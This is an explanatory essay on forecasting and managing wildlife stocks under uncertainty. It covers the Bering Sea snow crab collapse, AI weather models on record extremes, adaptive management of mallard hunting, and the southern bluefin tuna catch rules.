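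Federal scientists had surveyed Bering Sea snow crab with bottom trawls since 1975, and many experts rate Alaska's fisheries management among the best in the world. Unlike northern cod, the stock had not gone through years of overfishing hidden by a faulty estimate.

### From a record high to a closed fishery

The biomass of mature males, the figure managers watched most closely, grew less than projected in 2019, though Cody Szuwalski, who wrote the assessment, noted that "it is still increasing" (Saving Seafood, 2019). But a record group of younger crab, which had first appeared in the 2015 survey and should have replaced those males, fell in number by about half between 2018 and 2019.

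The 2020 survey was cancelled because of the pandemic. That year's catch limit was 45 million pounds (Saving Seafood, 2025), or about 20,400 tonnes, 62% above the 2018 limit. The 2021 survey then found fewer snow crab than any previous survey. The new assessment estimated 50,600 tonnes of mature males, well below the minimum threshold of 76,700 tonnes.

The federal government declared the stock overfished on 19 October 2021. In US law this label means that a stock is below its threshold, whatever the cause. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) also reports that no overfishing had taken place, meaning catches had stayed within the federal limit. In 2022 Alaska closed the fishery for two seasons.

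### The case for starvation

Szuwalski, Aydin and colleagues (2023), in *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab*, estimate that more than 10 billion crab disappeared between 2018 and 2021. Most of them probably died, rather than moving away or being missed by the survey. Surveys farther north did not find enough crab of the right sizes to explain the loss, and Russian scientists reported falling catch rates in 2020. Deeper water on the edge of the shelf has less than a tenth as much habitat, and catch rates in the 2022 fishery were the lowest on record. A faulty survey would probably have missed the similar Tanner crab too, but Tanner crab increased.

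To look for a cause, the team fitted a population model to the survey data for males and estimated the share that died each year. They then compared those death rates with possible causes from 1990 to 2019. The statistical models explained about 78% of the variation in death rates among immature crab and 71% among mature crab. Death rates were higher in both groups when the water was warmer, and higher among mature crab when they were more crowded. Trawling, cod predation, cannibalism and disease were not strongly associated with death rates.

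A marine heatwave warmed the Bering Sea in 2018 and 2019, and the "cold pool", the sea-floor water below 2°C where young crab live, was absent. The heat alone should not have killed them, since snow crab can function at up to 12°C in the laboratory. But their energy needs nearly double between 0°C and 3°C, roughly the change that immature crab experienced from 2017 to 2018. Because there were also record numbers of crab, the modelled part of the population needed four times as much food in 2018 as in 2017, and twice as much as in 1989, the previous peak year. The crab were also feeding over one of the smallest areas on record. In 2018, a crab with a shell 75 mm wide weighed about 156 grams, roughly 25 grams less than a crab of the same size from water of the same temperature in 2017.

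The evidence for starvation is good but indirect. Nobody counted starved crab on the sea floor, and Szuwalski and colleagues conclude only that starvation "likely played a role". Some rival explanations are weak. Cod ate about their usual share of the crab, and most of the missing crab were larger than cod usually eat in quantity. Trawling had been fairly steady for some 20 years, and the record group of young crab had grown up during that time. Disease is harder to dismiss, because surveys had recorded more cases of bitter crab syndrome, a fatal infection that tends to occur in warm water and dense groups of immature crab.

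### Why the past data were not enough

In 2018 scientists projected that catches would rise to levels not seen in decades. This was reasonable given the survey, which showed abundant young crab. Many of them would have grown large enough to catch under ordinary sea conditions.

By the food calculation, if the crab needed 100 units of food in 2018, they needed 50 in 1989 and 25 in 2017. If the sea floor could supply 70 units, no earlier year would have had a shortage, so the data for fitting a model would have included no deaths from one. If it could supply 120 units, the earlier data would look exactly the same, but there would have been no shortage in 2018 either. More years of data with needs below 50 would not have helped a forecaster determine which supply was right.

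The stock had collapsed once before, in the late 1990s, because too few young crab joined it. A model trained on that collapse would have predicted another from low recruitment, but recruitment looked excellent in 2018. Scientists had expected the loss of sea ice to reduce the stock, but not for at least another 20 years. Even a correct forecast of the heatwave would not have been enough to predict the crab's collapse, because species responded differently. Walleye pollock, for example, produced one of their largest year classes in 2018.

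Szuwalski and colleagues tested whether their models could have predicted the deaths. They removed the last one, two or three years of data, refitted the models and forecast the missing years. With data up to 2016, the models predicted a rise in deaths, but a smaller one than was estimated for 2019. This was an easy test, because the models received the actual temperatures for the missing years, which a forecaster in 2016 would have had to predict.

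The laboratory study of the crab's energy needs dates from 1989, and the 2018 survey supplied the temperatures, numbers and weights. Using both, someone could in principle have calculated in autumn 2018 that the crab needed twice as much food as in any earlier year. The calculation would not have shown how much food there was, but it would have been a reason to doubt the projection. An AI adviser that can search old laboratory studies might be more useful here than one that only fits curves to surveys, although that would need testing.

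### The year without a survey

The heatwave made the model's assumptions wrong and, separately, the cancellation of the 2020 survey removed the usual way of detecting the error. A survey that summer would probably have shown a further fall in crab numbers in time for the autumn decision, unless most of the deaths came later. Without it, nobody knows how the deaths were spread between 2019 and 2021.

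A survey could not have saved most of the crab. If each landed crab weighed about half a kilogram, the 2020 catch limit allowed the fishery to take about 41 million, or 0.4% of the 10 billion that disappeared. But the fishery takes large males, and the limit equalled about 40% of the 2021 assessment's estimate of the weight of mature males. A lower limit would have left more of them to breed.

Managers could have decided before the pandemic what to do if a survey was missed. One option is to cut the catch limit by a fixed percentage for each year without a survey. An AI adviser needs a similar rule, because it can produce a recommendation from old data as easily as from new data.

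### The stock and its model in 2026

The fishery reopened in October 2024 with a limit of 4.72 million pounds, which surprised many fishers, according to KUCB's *In surprising move, Bering Sea snow crab fishery to reopen* (2024). The limit rose to 9.3 million pounds in 2025. In 1991, crews caught more than 320 million pounds.

The stock has not recovered. Alaska News' *The snow crab limit is going up. There aren't more crab* (2026), an AI-drafted article that an editor reviewed, reports that the biomass of the large males that crews prefer fell by 29% in the 2026 survey. Their number was the fourth lowest in 44 years. Projections put recovery around 2029 or 2030 if the die-off does not recur.

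The full population model has also become unreliable. When scientists restarted it from 78 randomly varied starting points, only one run produced the original result. In October 2025 managers replaced it with a simpler method that smooths the survey data and cannot make forecasts. The assessment now lists "Unknown" for whether the stock is approaching an overfished condition. That is less useful to a manager than a forecast, but better than the confident projection of 2018.

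The proposed catch limit was less cautious. Federal scientists calculate how much catch would count as overfishing, then subtract a buffer for uncertainty to get a federal ceiling. The state sets its own limit below that ceiling. For 2025/26 the overfishing limit was 44.33 million pounds and the federal ceiling was 26.60 million, a buffer of 40%, according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *2025/2026 BSAI Crab TAC Industry Meeting*. The 2026 assessment proposed a buffer of only 20%, which would raise the ceiling by 13% to about 30 million pounds. These figures imply that the overfishing limit had fallen by about 15%. With the old buffer, the ceiling would have dropped to about 22.5 million pounds.

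The proposed ceiling was 7% more than the weight of all the preferred males the survey found. The state's limit has been much lower than the ceiling, so crews would be unlikely to catch that much. *Bering Sea crabbers buoyed by increased catch limits this season* (Reuther, 2026) gives 15 October as the opening date for the snow crab, red king crab and Tanner crab seasons.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

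Weather offers better tests of AI models outside their training range than fisheries do, because developers have decades of global data and can check a forecast within days. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on the data with strong cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) removed. They tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

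The two versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned from weak storms how strong ones behave. A manager who compared only average scores would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, and they could forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill. Experience from elsewhere can apparently fill part of a gap in the local record. For snow crab, the nearest equivalent was the collapse of Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska after an earlier marine heatwave, probably also from starvation. A model trained on many stocks might have learned from that case, but it would also have had to predict that snow crab would respond like those cod and unlike pollock.

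Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reached a similar result with real records in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, also from 2025. AI models often beat the leading physics-based forecast on standard tests, but for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had larger errors than the European weather centre's physics-based model at nearly all forecast lengths. The three AI models predicted too few records, and the more a hot record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it.

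All of these AI models date from 2022 or 2023, so newer ones may do better. But the physics-based model, like the physical half of the Lake Geneva model, relies on dependable equations, and biologists have none as dependable for predicting how many crab will starve.

### Whether a warning could have come in time

In 2018, according to Saving Seafood, the federal council's crab experts called for extra caution, citing warm bottom water and the missing cold pool, but apparently only for Bristol Bay red king crab. That stock was already shrinking, and its model fitted the new survey badly. Snow crab lived in the same warm sea, but their survey numbers were excellent.

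Some researchers look for warnings in the data. As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. Its fluctuations grow larger, and each measurement becomes more like the one before. For example, if the share of each disturbance to a stock that remains after a year rises from 50% to 90%, the variance of the stock's fluctuations roughly quadruples. But with only 20 yearly surveys, an estimate of the initial 50% share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so a manager could easily miss the early part of the change.

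Even a clear warning signal may come too late. In *Turning back from the brink* (2009), Biggs, Carpenter and Brock simulated a lake fishery that could shift suddenly to a different state because of either angling or shoreline development. Managers can restrict angling quickly, and in the simulations this could prevent the shift even after it had begun. They can restore a damaged shoreline only gradually, so they had to start well before the shift. The warning signals rose sharply only once the shift was under way, which was often too late to prevent it.

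The snow crab case was harder still because fishing was not killing most of the crab, so managers could stop fishing at once but could not remove the main cause, the warm sea. Critical slowing down also need not come before a collapse caused by a sudden heatwave, because the stock may recover normally from small disturbances until the heatwave arrives.

Machine learning has improved these signals in some tests. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury et al., 2021) describes a neural network trained on simulated systems approaching tipping points. It generally outperformed variance and similarity between successive measurements, but it learned from series of 500 or 1,500 points, and the snow crab survey adds one point a year. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien et al., 2023) reports tests on plankton records from lakes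 around the world. Most signals did no better than chance, and a different machine-learned detector performed poorly. Many of the abrupt changes in those lakes were not the kind of tipping points the methods are meant to detect.

False alarms would be a problem even for a much better detector. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stocks are about to collapse, and a detector catches 80% of them but gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy stocks. It would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If a manager closed a fishery at every alarm, about 70% of the closures would be unnecessary. Such closures can be expensive, since the snow crab catch was worth about $150 million a year before the collapse. An extra survey or a temporary cut in the catch would be a cheaper response to an alarm.

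## North American mallards: learning from the results of management

No survey before 2018 could have shown how much food the Bering Sea floor could supply, because the crab had never needed so much. Managers partly control which situations enter their records, since they choose the catch limits. In adaptive management, they use that control deliberately, designing management so that they can learn from its results how the system works.

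The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They argued that the study of a policy's effects should continue after the policy begins. In the same year the fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn expressed the idea mathematically in *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management*, and Walters developed it further in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

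Adaptive management can be passive or active. A passive manager takes the action that looks best on current evidence, and any learning is incidental. An active manager also values the information an action would produce, and may accept a smaller harvest this year to learn more.

### How the duck scheme works

The United States has managed duck hunting adaptively since 1995. The federal government sets limits on the season, and each state chooses its dates within them. In the Mississippi and Central flyways, two of the country's four administrative regions for migrating birds, the limits depend on mid-continent mallards, which breed mainly on the northern prairies and around the Great Lakes. In the Mississippi Flyway, a liberal season lasts 60 days and a hunter may take up to six ducks a day. A moderate season lasts 45 days, and a restrictive one lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a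 day. The government can also close the season.

Biologists had argued for decades about how hunting affects mallard survival. Some thought hunting deaths were additive, coming on top of natural deaths, while others thought they were compensatory, meaning that fewer birds die of other causes when hunters kill more, at least up to some threshold. Biologists also disagreed about how much crowding reduces breeding. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2022 Hunting Season* (2021) describes four models, which combine each view of survival with either a weak or a strong effect of crowding.

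Under the original scheme, each model predicted the number of mallards for the next spring. Air crews then counted the birds and the prairie ponds where they breed. Models that had predicted the count well were given more weight, and the others less. A computer used the new weights to find the hunting season that would give the largest long-term harvest, with a penalty if the population was likely to fall below a goal of 8.5 million.

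The result is a table that anyone can read. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season* (2024) reports a 2024 count of 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds. For those numbers, the table prescribes a liberal season. With about the same number of ponds, it would have prescribed a moderate season for 5 million mallards, a restrictive one for 4.5 million and a closure for 3.75 million.

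Regulators now set hunting rules well before the season. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) is meant to inform the rules for 2027–28, so another breeding season will pass before they take effect. After a drought in 2021, some biologists doubted that the liberal season already chosen for 2022–23 was still appropriate. According to the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024), nobody had defined which conditions would justify changing it.

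### One update, step by step

Suppose there are only two models, each with a weight of 50%. One predicts 8 million birds and the other predicts 10 million, both with a standard deviation of 1 million. The surveyors count 8.5 million. Bayes' theorem multiplies each old weight by the probability the model gave to that count:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(count − prediction)² / (2 × SD²))

The first model was off by 0.5 million, which gives a factor of 0.88. The second was off by 1.5 million, which gives 0.32. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 73% and 27%.

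If the models had instead predicted 8.9 and 9.1 million, the same count would have moved the weights only to 52.5% and 47.5%. The expected evidence from a survey grows with the square of the gap between the predictions, so if the gap shrinks from 2 million birds to 0.2 million, managers need about a hundred times as many surveys to learn the same amount.

### What 24 surveys settled

The four mallard models started with equal weights in 1995. By 2019, after 24 spring surveys, the two models with weak crowding effects together had more than 99% of the weight. The two with additive hunting deaths had only 72%, up from 50%, which is about as large a shift as the single count produced in the worked example. In its report for the 2004 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had put their combined weight at 58% and called the evidence equivocal.

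The difference comes from the mallard population, which ranged from about 6.3 million to 11.9 million during those years. This natural variation provided a good test of the two crowding models because their predictions differ much more at high populations. With an average number of ponds and 6 million mallards, the weak-crowding model predicts 0.86 young females per adult female in autumn, and the strong-crowding model predicts 0.93. At 11 million mallards, they predict 0.67 and 0.36.

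Hunting rules provided almost no test, because the season has been liberal every year since 1995, according to the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission. The table below combines the old survival models with current estimates of the number of adult males that hunters shoot and retrieve, and allows for a further 20% that are hit but never retrieved.

| Season | Share shot and retrieved | Yearly survival if additive | Yearly survival if compensatory |
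|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (some birds still shot in Canada) | 0.9% | 78% | 65% |
| Restrictive | 5.5% | 74% | 65% |
| Moderate | 9.4% | 70% | 65% |
| Liberal | 11.1% | 68% | 65% |

The models' survival predictions differ by 13 percentage points when the season is closed and by only 3 when it is liberal. Even those 3 points partly cancel in the total count, because the additive model predicts lower survival than the compensatory one for young males (58% against 65%), which hunters shoot at nearly twice the adult rate. The models' predictions of the total population are typically off by about 17%, so another 24 liberal seasons might not settle the question either.

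Whether hunting deaths are compensatory or additive matters most when mallards are scarce. If they are compensatory, the best policy is a liberal season however few birds there are, but if they are additive, managers should restrict hunting. The question would be just as hard to settle for an AI adviser trained only on the records since 1995.

Managers changed the liberal season once, in 2002, allowing it to open about a week earlier and close about a week later. They expected this to raise the harvest rate by about 15%, but the current estimate of the increase is about 4%. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service strongly cautions that a reliable estimate would need an experiment with controls and randomly assigned rules.

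### A new model and older data

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service could not update the weights in 2020 or 2021, because the pandemic stopped the surveys. In 2022 it replaced the four models and their weights with a single model that estimates the effect of hunting directly from counts, leg bands returned by hunters and the ages of the birds they shoot. The new model can represent partial compensation, which neither of the old survival models could.

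The estimates for the 2025 season imply that about 76% of adult males would survive a year without hunting and 69% survive a year with a liberal season. If hunting deaths were fully additive, only 66% would survive a year with a liberal season. Hunting therefore seems to reduce adult male survival by about two thirds as much as it would if its deaths were fully additive. A similar calculation gives about half for adult females.

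This is a more useful answer than a 72% weight, and it probably depends heavily on older data. The new model uses records from 1974 onwards, which include the restrictive seasons of 1988 to 1993. But managers usually restrict hunting when ducks are already doing badly, so some of the apparent effect of the rules may come from drought or other conditions in those years. The 76% is also an extrapolation, since every season in the record included hunting.

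### The trawl closures on Australia's North West Shelf

In the 1970s, Taiwanese trawlers began fishing heavily on the North West Shelf, off Western Australia. Catches of valuable emperors and snappers fell, while less valuable threadfin breams and lizardfish became more common. The nets also brought up fewer sponges. Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, considered four explanations. Each group of fish might have been responding to fishing in its own way. The valuable fish might have been suppressing the others until trawlers removed them, or the less valuable fish might have been suppressing the valuable ones. The trawls might also have been destroying the sponges and other seabed life that the valuable fish depend on.

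The existing data fitted all four explanations reasonably well, but the explanations had different implications for managers. If habitat was the problem, a trap fishery could eventually catch more of the valuable fish than trawlers. Sainsbury's team calculated the expected value of several experiments before choosing one, weighing the lost trawl catch against the chance of finding a better policy. Managers then closed one area to trawling in 1985 and a second in 1987, and left a third open.

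Emperors, snappers and small seabed organisms increased in the area closed first and declined in the open area. These results favoured the habitat explanation, and managers later kept trawlers out of much of the shelf and allowed trap fishing there. Large sponges grew back more slowly than the scientists had assumed, so a shorter experiment might have missed part of the effect.

Each treatment was applied to only one area, so local differences could explain some of the result. Still, managers learned more about trawling from a few years of deliberately treating areas differently than from the previous decade of catches. The experiment was easier to arrange than most because foreign boats, which needed Australia's permission to fish, bore much of the cost.

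### When every model is wrong

The models' weights always add up to 100%, even if none of the models is any good. If the surveyors in the worked example had counted 14 million birds, the model that predicted 10 million would have missed by four standard deviations. Its weight would still have risen from 50% to more than 99.99%, because the other model did even worse. A manager who looked only at the weights would have become almost certain of a model that had just failed badly. Updating can also favour a model that forecasts well but gives poor advice, as it did for Boettiger's simulated manager. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service warns that a model can predict well for reasons unrelated to the biology it is meant to represent.

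Double-loop learning means revising the set of models, or the objective and the available actions, instead of only updating the weights. Mallard managers had a reason to consider it in 1999, when all four models underestimated the population's growth from about 9.9 to 11.1 million. In 2002 they revised the models extensively, partly because the old estimates of survival and reproduction appeared too high, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. The single model of 2022 was a second major revision.

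The objective has also changed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now describes its aim as the largest long-term harvest, without the earlier penalty for falling below 8.5 million birds, which it had said made its strategy more conservative. The same count can now justify a more liberal season even if nobody has learned anything new about mallards, so any comparison of old and new recommendations has to account for the change.

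Managers can test a set of models for failure instead of waiting for an obvious surprise. *Detecting Failure of Climate Predictions* (Runge and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of whether the models' forecasts are well calibrated at every level. For example, about a tenth of the observations should fall below the 10% point of the forecasts. The whole set fails if no weighted mixture of the models passes. Runge and colleagues found that the test would have detected a shift in the range of northern pintails, another North American duck, 20 years before anyone discovered it.

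### Why most adaptive management fails

The mallard scheme is unusual because it has lasted. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed, in that nobody carried out the planned experiment, and the few that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. He gave three main reasons: agencies lacked the money for extra monitoring, decision-makers would not admit uncertainty, and too few people were willing to do the hard work of running such a programme.

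*Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) reports a search that found 1,336 articles, but only 61 of them claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Agencies don't always publish their work in journals, so the true number of working projects is probably higher. But without published data, outsiders can't check whether a project's managers learned anything.

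A more recent review, *Understanding and Overcoming Obstacles in Adaptive Management* (Månsson and colleagues, 2023), found that many obstacles lie outside the projects. Laws and institutions may be too rigid for managers to act on what they learn, even when the monitoring is good.

The duck scheme now has trouble funding its monitoring too. The Harvest Management Working Group reported in 2023 that the survey branch's operating funds, excluding salaries, had fallen by 21% since 2015. The Fish and Wildlife Service had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier, and almost no backups if one fell ill during the survey. Representatives of the Atlantic Flyway warned that managers' knowledge of the ducks would become "murkier" as monitoring declined, while the system was changing faster.

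### Experiments that are too risky or unfair

The most informative experiment on mallards would be to close the season for a few years while the birds were plentiful, but the current rules don't allow this. In 2003, at the request of the regional councils that represent the states, the federal agency agreed not to close the season when there were at least 5.5 million mallards, a threshold it later lowered to 4.75 million after redefining the population. There is a reasonable case for that choice, because hunters would lose whole seasons to answer a question that affects decisions mainly when mallards are scarce, which has been rare.

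Hunting restrictions may become less rare. Murphey (2026), in *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, published by the hunting and conservation group Ducks Unlimited, reports that the mallard count fell by 11% in 2026 to its lowest level since 1993. The group's scientists blame several years of drought and reject claims that hunting rules are responsible. Drought is a good explanation for the decline, and the rules have hardly changed since 1997. But this doesn't show how many more mallards there would be with a shorter season. Murphey expects another liberal season in 2027–28. If numbers keep falling, managers will eventually restrict hunting, but they will have trouble separating the effect of the new rules from that of the weather.

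The opposite experiment, letting hunters kill far more birds to see whether the population can sustain the loss, would be dangerous when the population is small. If hunting deaths are additive, managers might learn this only after doing damage that takes many years to repair. Experiments that reduce the harvest are usually safer for the animals, but they can be unfair to people. A closure that reduces a large company's profit may deprive a small-boat crew of its livelihood or a community of its food. The people who lose most may have no say in the experiment and may have left the fishery by the time anyone benefits from the results.

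Managers can reduce the unfairness by paying people for their losses, rotating closures between areas, or asking for volunteers. South Dakota and Nebraska have been testing an optional second kind of duck licence. Hunters who choose it may take fewer birds than under the ordinary rules, but they don't have to identify the species. By the third season, 8% of registered duck hunters in South Dakota and 13% in Nebraska had signed up, according to the Harvest Management Working Group. Volunteers may behave differently from other hunters, though, so the results may not show what would happen if everyone had to use the new licence.

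## Southern bluefin tuna: following a tested rule unless set conditions fail

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna calculate their catch limit with a rule that scientists first tried out on simulated fisheries. Each year, scientists check whether the real fishery still resembles the simulated ones, using tests the countries wrote down in advance for whether to change a limit they had already set. After the 2021 drought, US duck managers had no agreed test for whether to change a season they had already chosen.

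Southern bluefin is a large, valuable fish that Japan buys for sashimi. Catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has managed the stock since 1994. Its members are Australia and Japan, which have the largest shares of the catch, and New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, South Africa and the European Union. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) put the spawning stock at 3% to 7% of its original size.

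### Years without agreement

For almost a decade the members struggled to agree on a total allowable catch because the stock assessments were so uncertain (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010, *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*). Much of the argument was about the catch rates of Japanese longliners, boats that set long lines of baited hooks. The fleet was fishing in fewer places, and nobody knew how many tuna were in the places it no longer fished. One method assumed that unfished squares of sea held about as many tuna as similar fished squares, and another assumed that they held none. If boats stop visiting 60 of 100 squares and their catch rates in the other 40 stay the same, the first method shows no change in the stock and the second shows a 60% fall.

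In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme, on top of its normal quota, to find out what was in those squares. Australia and New Zealand took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 1999 ordered a halt to experimental fishing outside the agreed quotas. A year later an arbitration panel ruled it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and lifted the order.

The catch records were also too low. To correct them, the commission's scientists multiply the main longline fleet's reported catch for each year from 1989 to 2005 by between 1.24 and 2.66, according to the CCSBT specification of its current rule. They don't know how much of the unreported catch came from trips that crews had reported. Their working assumption is a quarter, which would make the true 1994 catch rate 44% higher than recorded. If all of it came from those trips, the true rate would be 166%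 higher.

### How to test a rule in simulation

In 2002 the commission began to develop a management procedure, an agreed package of data, analysis and harvest control rule that managers follow by default. Its scientists recommended one in 2005, but the evidence of unreported catches undermined the data behind it, and the members never used it. They adopted another in 2011.

Management strategy evaluation, the method for testing such packages, comes from whaling. Scientists at the International Whaling Commission could not agree on the size of whale stocks, so in the late 1980s and early 1990s they compared rival catch rules on simulated stocks. The commission accepted the winning rule but has never used it to set commercial catches, because its ban on commercial whaling is still in force. *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (Butterworth, 2008) draws particularly on the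 commission's experience.

Scientists first build operating models, which simulate different versions of what the fishery might be like. For the tuna, the versions differed in the natural death rate, how much recruitment falls when spawners are scarce, and how catch rates should be interpreted. The computer then generates the data that scientists would collect in each version, including realistic errors. A candidate rule uses only these data to set a catch limit, the simulated fleet catches that amount, and the stock grows or shrinks before the next round. After thousands of runs, scientists compare the rules by how often the stock recovered, how much the fleet caught and how sharply the catch limit changed from one period to the next.

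Suppose there are two operating models for the small fishery with a limit of 125 tonnes. In one, the stock starts at 500 tonnes and the assessments are right. In the other, it starts at 400 tonnes and the assessments are always 25% too high. The table gives the long-run result of three rules.

| Rule | Assessments right | Assessments 25% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 125 tonnes every year | Stock 500, catch 125 | Fishery collapses in year 18 |
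| Catch 25% of the estimated stock | Stock 500, catch 125 | Stock 375, catch 117 |
| Catch 15% of the estimated stock | Stock 700, catch 105 | Stock 625, catch 117 |

People can reject the first rule without knowing which model is true. With random bad years it would fail in both models, since 125 tonnes is the most the stock can ever grow. The choice between the other two depends on how much catch people would give up to have more fish in the sea, and they can't use simulation to decide that.

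The tuna commission's members made this kind of choice in 2011. According to CCSBT (2011), they still had to decide whether the stock should reach its first target by 2030 or 2035, whether to cap each change in the catch limit at 3,000 or 5,000 tonnes, and how large the first increase could be. They chose the later date and the smaller cap.

### The Bali Procedure

The members named the 2011 rule the Bali Procedure, after the place where they adopted it. The target was a 70% chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. Scientists adjusted one number in the rule until the stock reached that size by 2035 in 70% of the simulated futures, giving more weight to the more plausible models. The real chance is 70% only if the models and their weights are about right.

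The rule set the catch limit for three years at a time, and any change had to be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes. The rule used longline catch rates for older fish and an aerial survey for young ones, in which spotters flew 15 lines over the Great Australian Bight each summer and estimated the size of the schools. A simple model smoothed both series.

CCSBT (2012) reports that the scientists had trouble choosing between two candidate rules, so they used the average of both results. The first rule followed the trend in older fish over seven years. Growth of 2% a year raised the limit by 6%, and a decline of 2% a year cut it by 3%. On its own, this rule would have been rash because it raised the catch faster than it lowered it. The second rule moved the limit halfway towards a target catch that depended heavily on the number of young fish. The target fell by 70% if that number was half its past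 average, but rose by only 19% if it was double.

### The Cape Town Procedure

The aerial survey ended in 2017, and two years later the commission adopted a new rule, the Cape Town Procedure. According to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, the new rule is designed to give a 50% chance of reaching 30% of the original stock by 2035, while keeping the earlier 70% chance of reaching 20%. The three-year periods and the limits on changes stayed the same.

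The number of two-year-old fish now comes from gene tagging. In 2017 a field team took a tiny piece of tissue from 6,480 two-year-olds and released them. The next year scientists compared their DNA with samples from 11,932 three-year-olds in the harvest, and 67 matched:

number of fish = 6,480 × 11,932 / 67 ≈ 1.15 million

The typical error is about 1/√67, or 12%. The first year of the programme produced only 20 matches, which gives an error of 22%.

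Adults are counted through their relatives. If there are few adults in the sea, an adult in the sample is more likely to be the parent of a young fish in the sample, and two young fish are more likely to share a parent. A population model turns the number of such pairs into a trend. Neither genetic method depends on how good crews are at finding fish, which was the weakness of the catch rates for northern cod. But the Cape Town Procedure also uses Japanese catch rates, and combines the three like this:

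new limit = old limit × (1 + catch-rate change + adult change) × young-fish factor

CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the calculation for 2027 to 2029, when the old limit was 20,647 tonnes.

| Input | Value | No change if between | Effect on limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-rate index, 4-year average | 1.99 | 0.45 and 1.42 | +36.1% |
| Two-year-olds, 5-year average | 1.83 million | 1.0 and 2.6 million | none |
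| Trend in adults | just above the required growth | (no such range) | +0.8% |

Together these make 37%, or 7,633 tonnes. The cap reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, so the new limit is 23,647.

Almost the whole increase therefore comes from the catch rates, the input that the members argued about in the 1990s. Because of the cap, the rule would still have given the full 3,000-tonne increase if the catch-rate average had been 18% lower. If the average had been 29% lower, the increase would have been about 170 tonnes.

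### Catch limits and stock estimates since 2011

| Years | Yearly limit (tonnes) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 9,449 | none |
| 2012 | 10,449 | Bali |
| 2013 | 10,949 | Bali |
| 2014 | 12,449 | Bali |
| 2015–2017 | 14,647 | Bali |
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 | Bali |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 | Cape Town |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | Cape Town |
| 2027–2029 | 23,647 | Cape Town |

The stock has grown while the catch limit has more than doubled. Scientists now report the stock's total reproductive output, which gives older fish more weight. By that measure, the stock doubled from 10% of its original level in 2009 to 20% in 2020, according to CCSBT's *Chairman’s report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025). The commission's own summary gives a fourfold rise, from about 5% in 2010 to about 20% in 2020, but those two figures come from different measures.

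The estimate rose from 23% (range 21–29%) in 2023 to 28% (range 21–37%) in 2026. The ranges overlap so much that the latest rise is uncertain, and the weight of fish aged ten or older rose only from 22% to 23% of its original level. Fishing is still fairly light, at 55% of the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield, according to CCSBT's 2026 assessment.

Not all of the credit belongs to the rule. The members had already agreed to cut the catch by about a fifth in 2009, and the scientists' corrections for unreported longline catch stop after 2005. Every result from the rule so far has also been an increase or no change, so the members' willingness to accept a cut under the rule is still untested.

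### When the members may set the rule aside

A management procedure should not run unattended in conditions that nobody simulated. The commission therefore defines exceptional circumstances, under which following the rule may be very risky or inappropriate. Its scientific committee checks for them every year. Examples include:

- data that fall outside the range of 95% of the simulations
- missing data that make the calculation impossible
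- important new knowledge about the fish's biology
- catches above the limit, including unreported ones.

The committee also carries out a full stock assessment every three years and reviews the whole procedure every six.

A failed check doesn't automatically change the catch limit. The committee first judges how serious the problem is. For a minor problem it may only ask for more data or another analysis, and for a lasting one it may recommend developing a new procedure. If the limit itself looks dangerous, an urgent assessment determines how far to change it. When the danger is overfishing, the committee may not recommend a limit higher than the one the rule gives. It may need to go lower, because the rule can cut the limit by at most 3,000 tonnes every three years, about 13% of the limit for 2027 to 2029, and a collapse like the snow crab's would require a much larger cut. The members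 make the final decision.

In 2012 the aerial survey found very few young fish, a result at the edge of the simulated range. The committee kept the limit unchanged and asked for further analysis, because the Bali Procedure had worked adequately in simulations with poor recruitment. Scientists later traced a surprisingly high catch rate for 2018 to the way their statistical model filled in values for places where nobody had fished. They tested a replacement in further simulations and adopted it in 2022.

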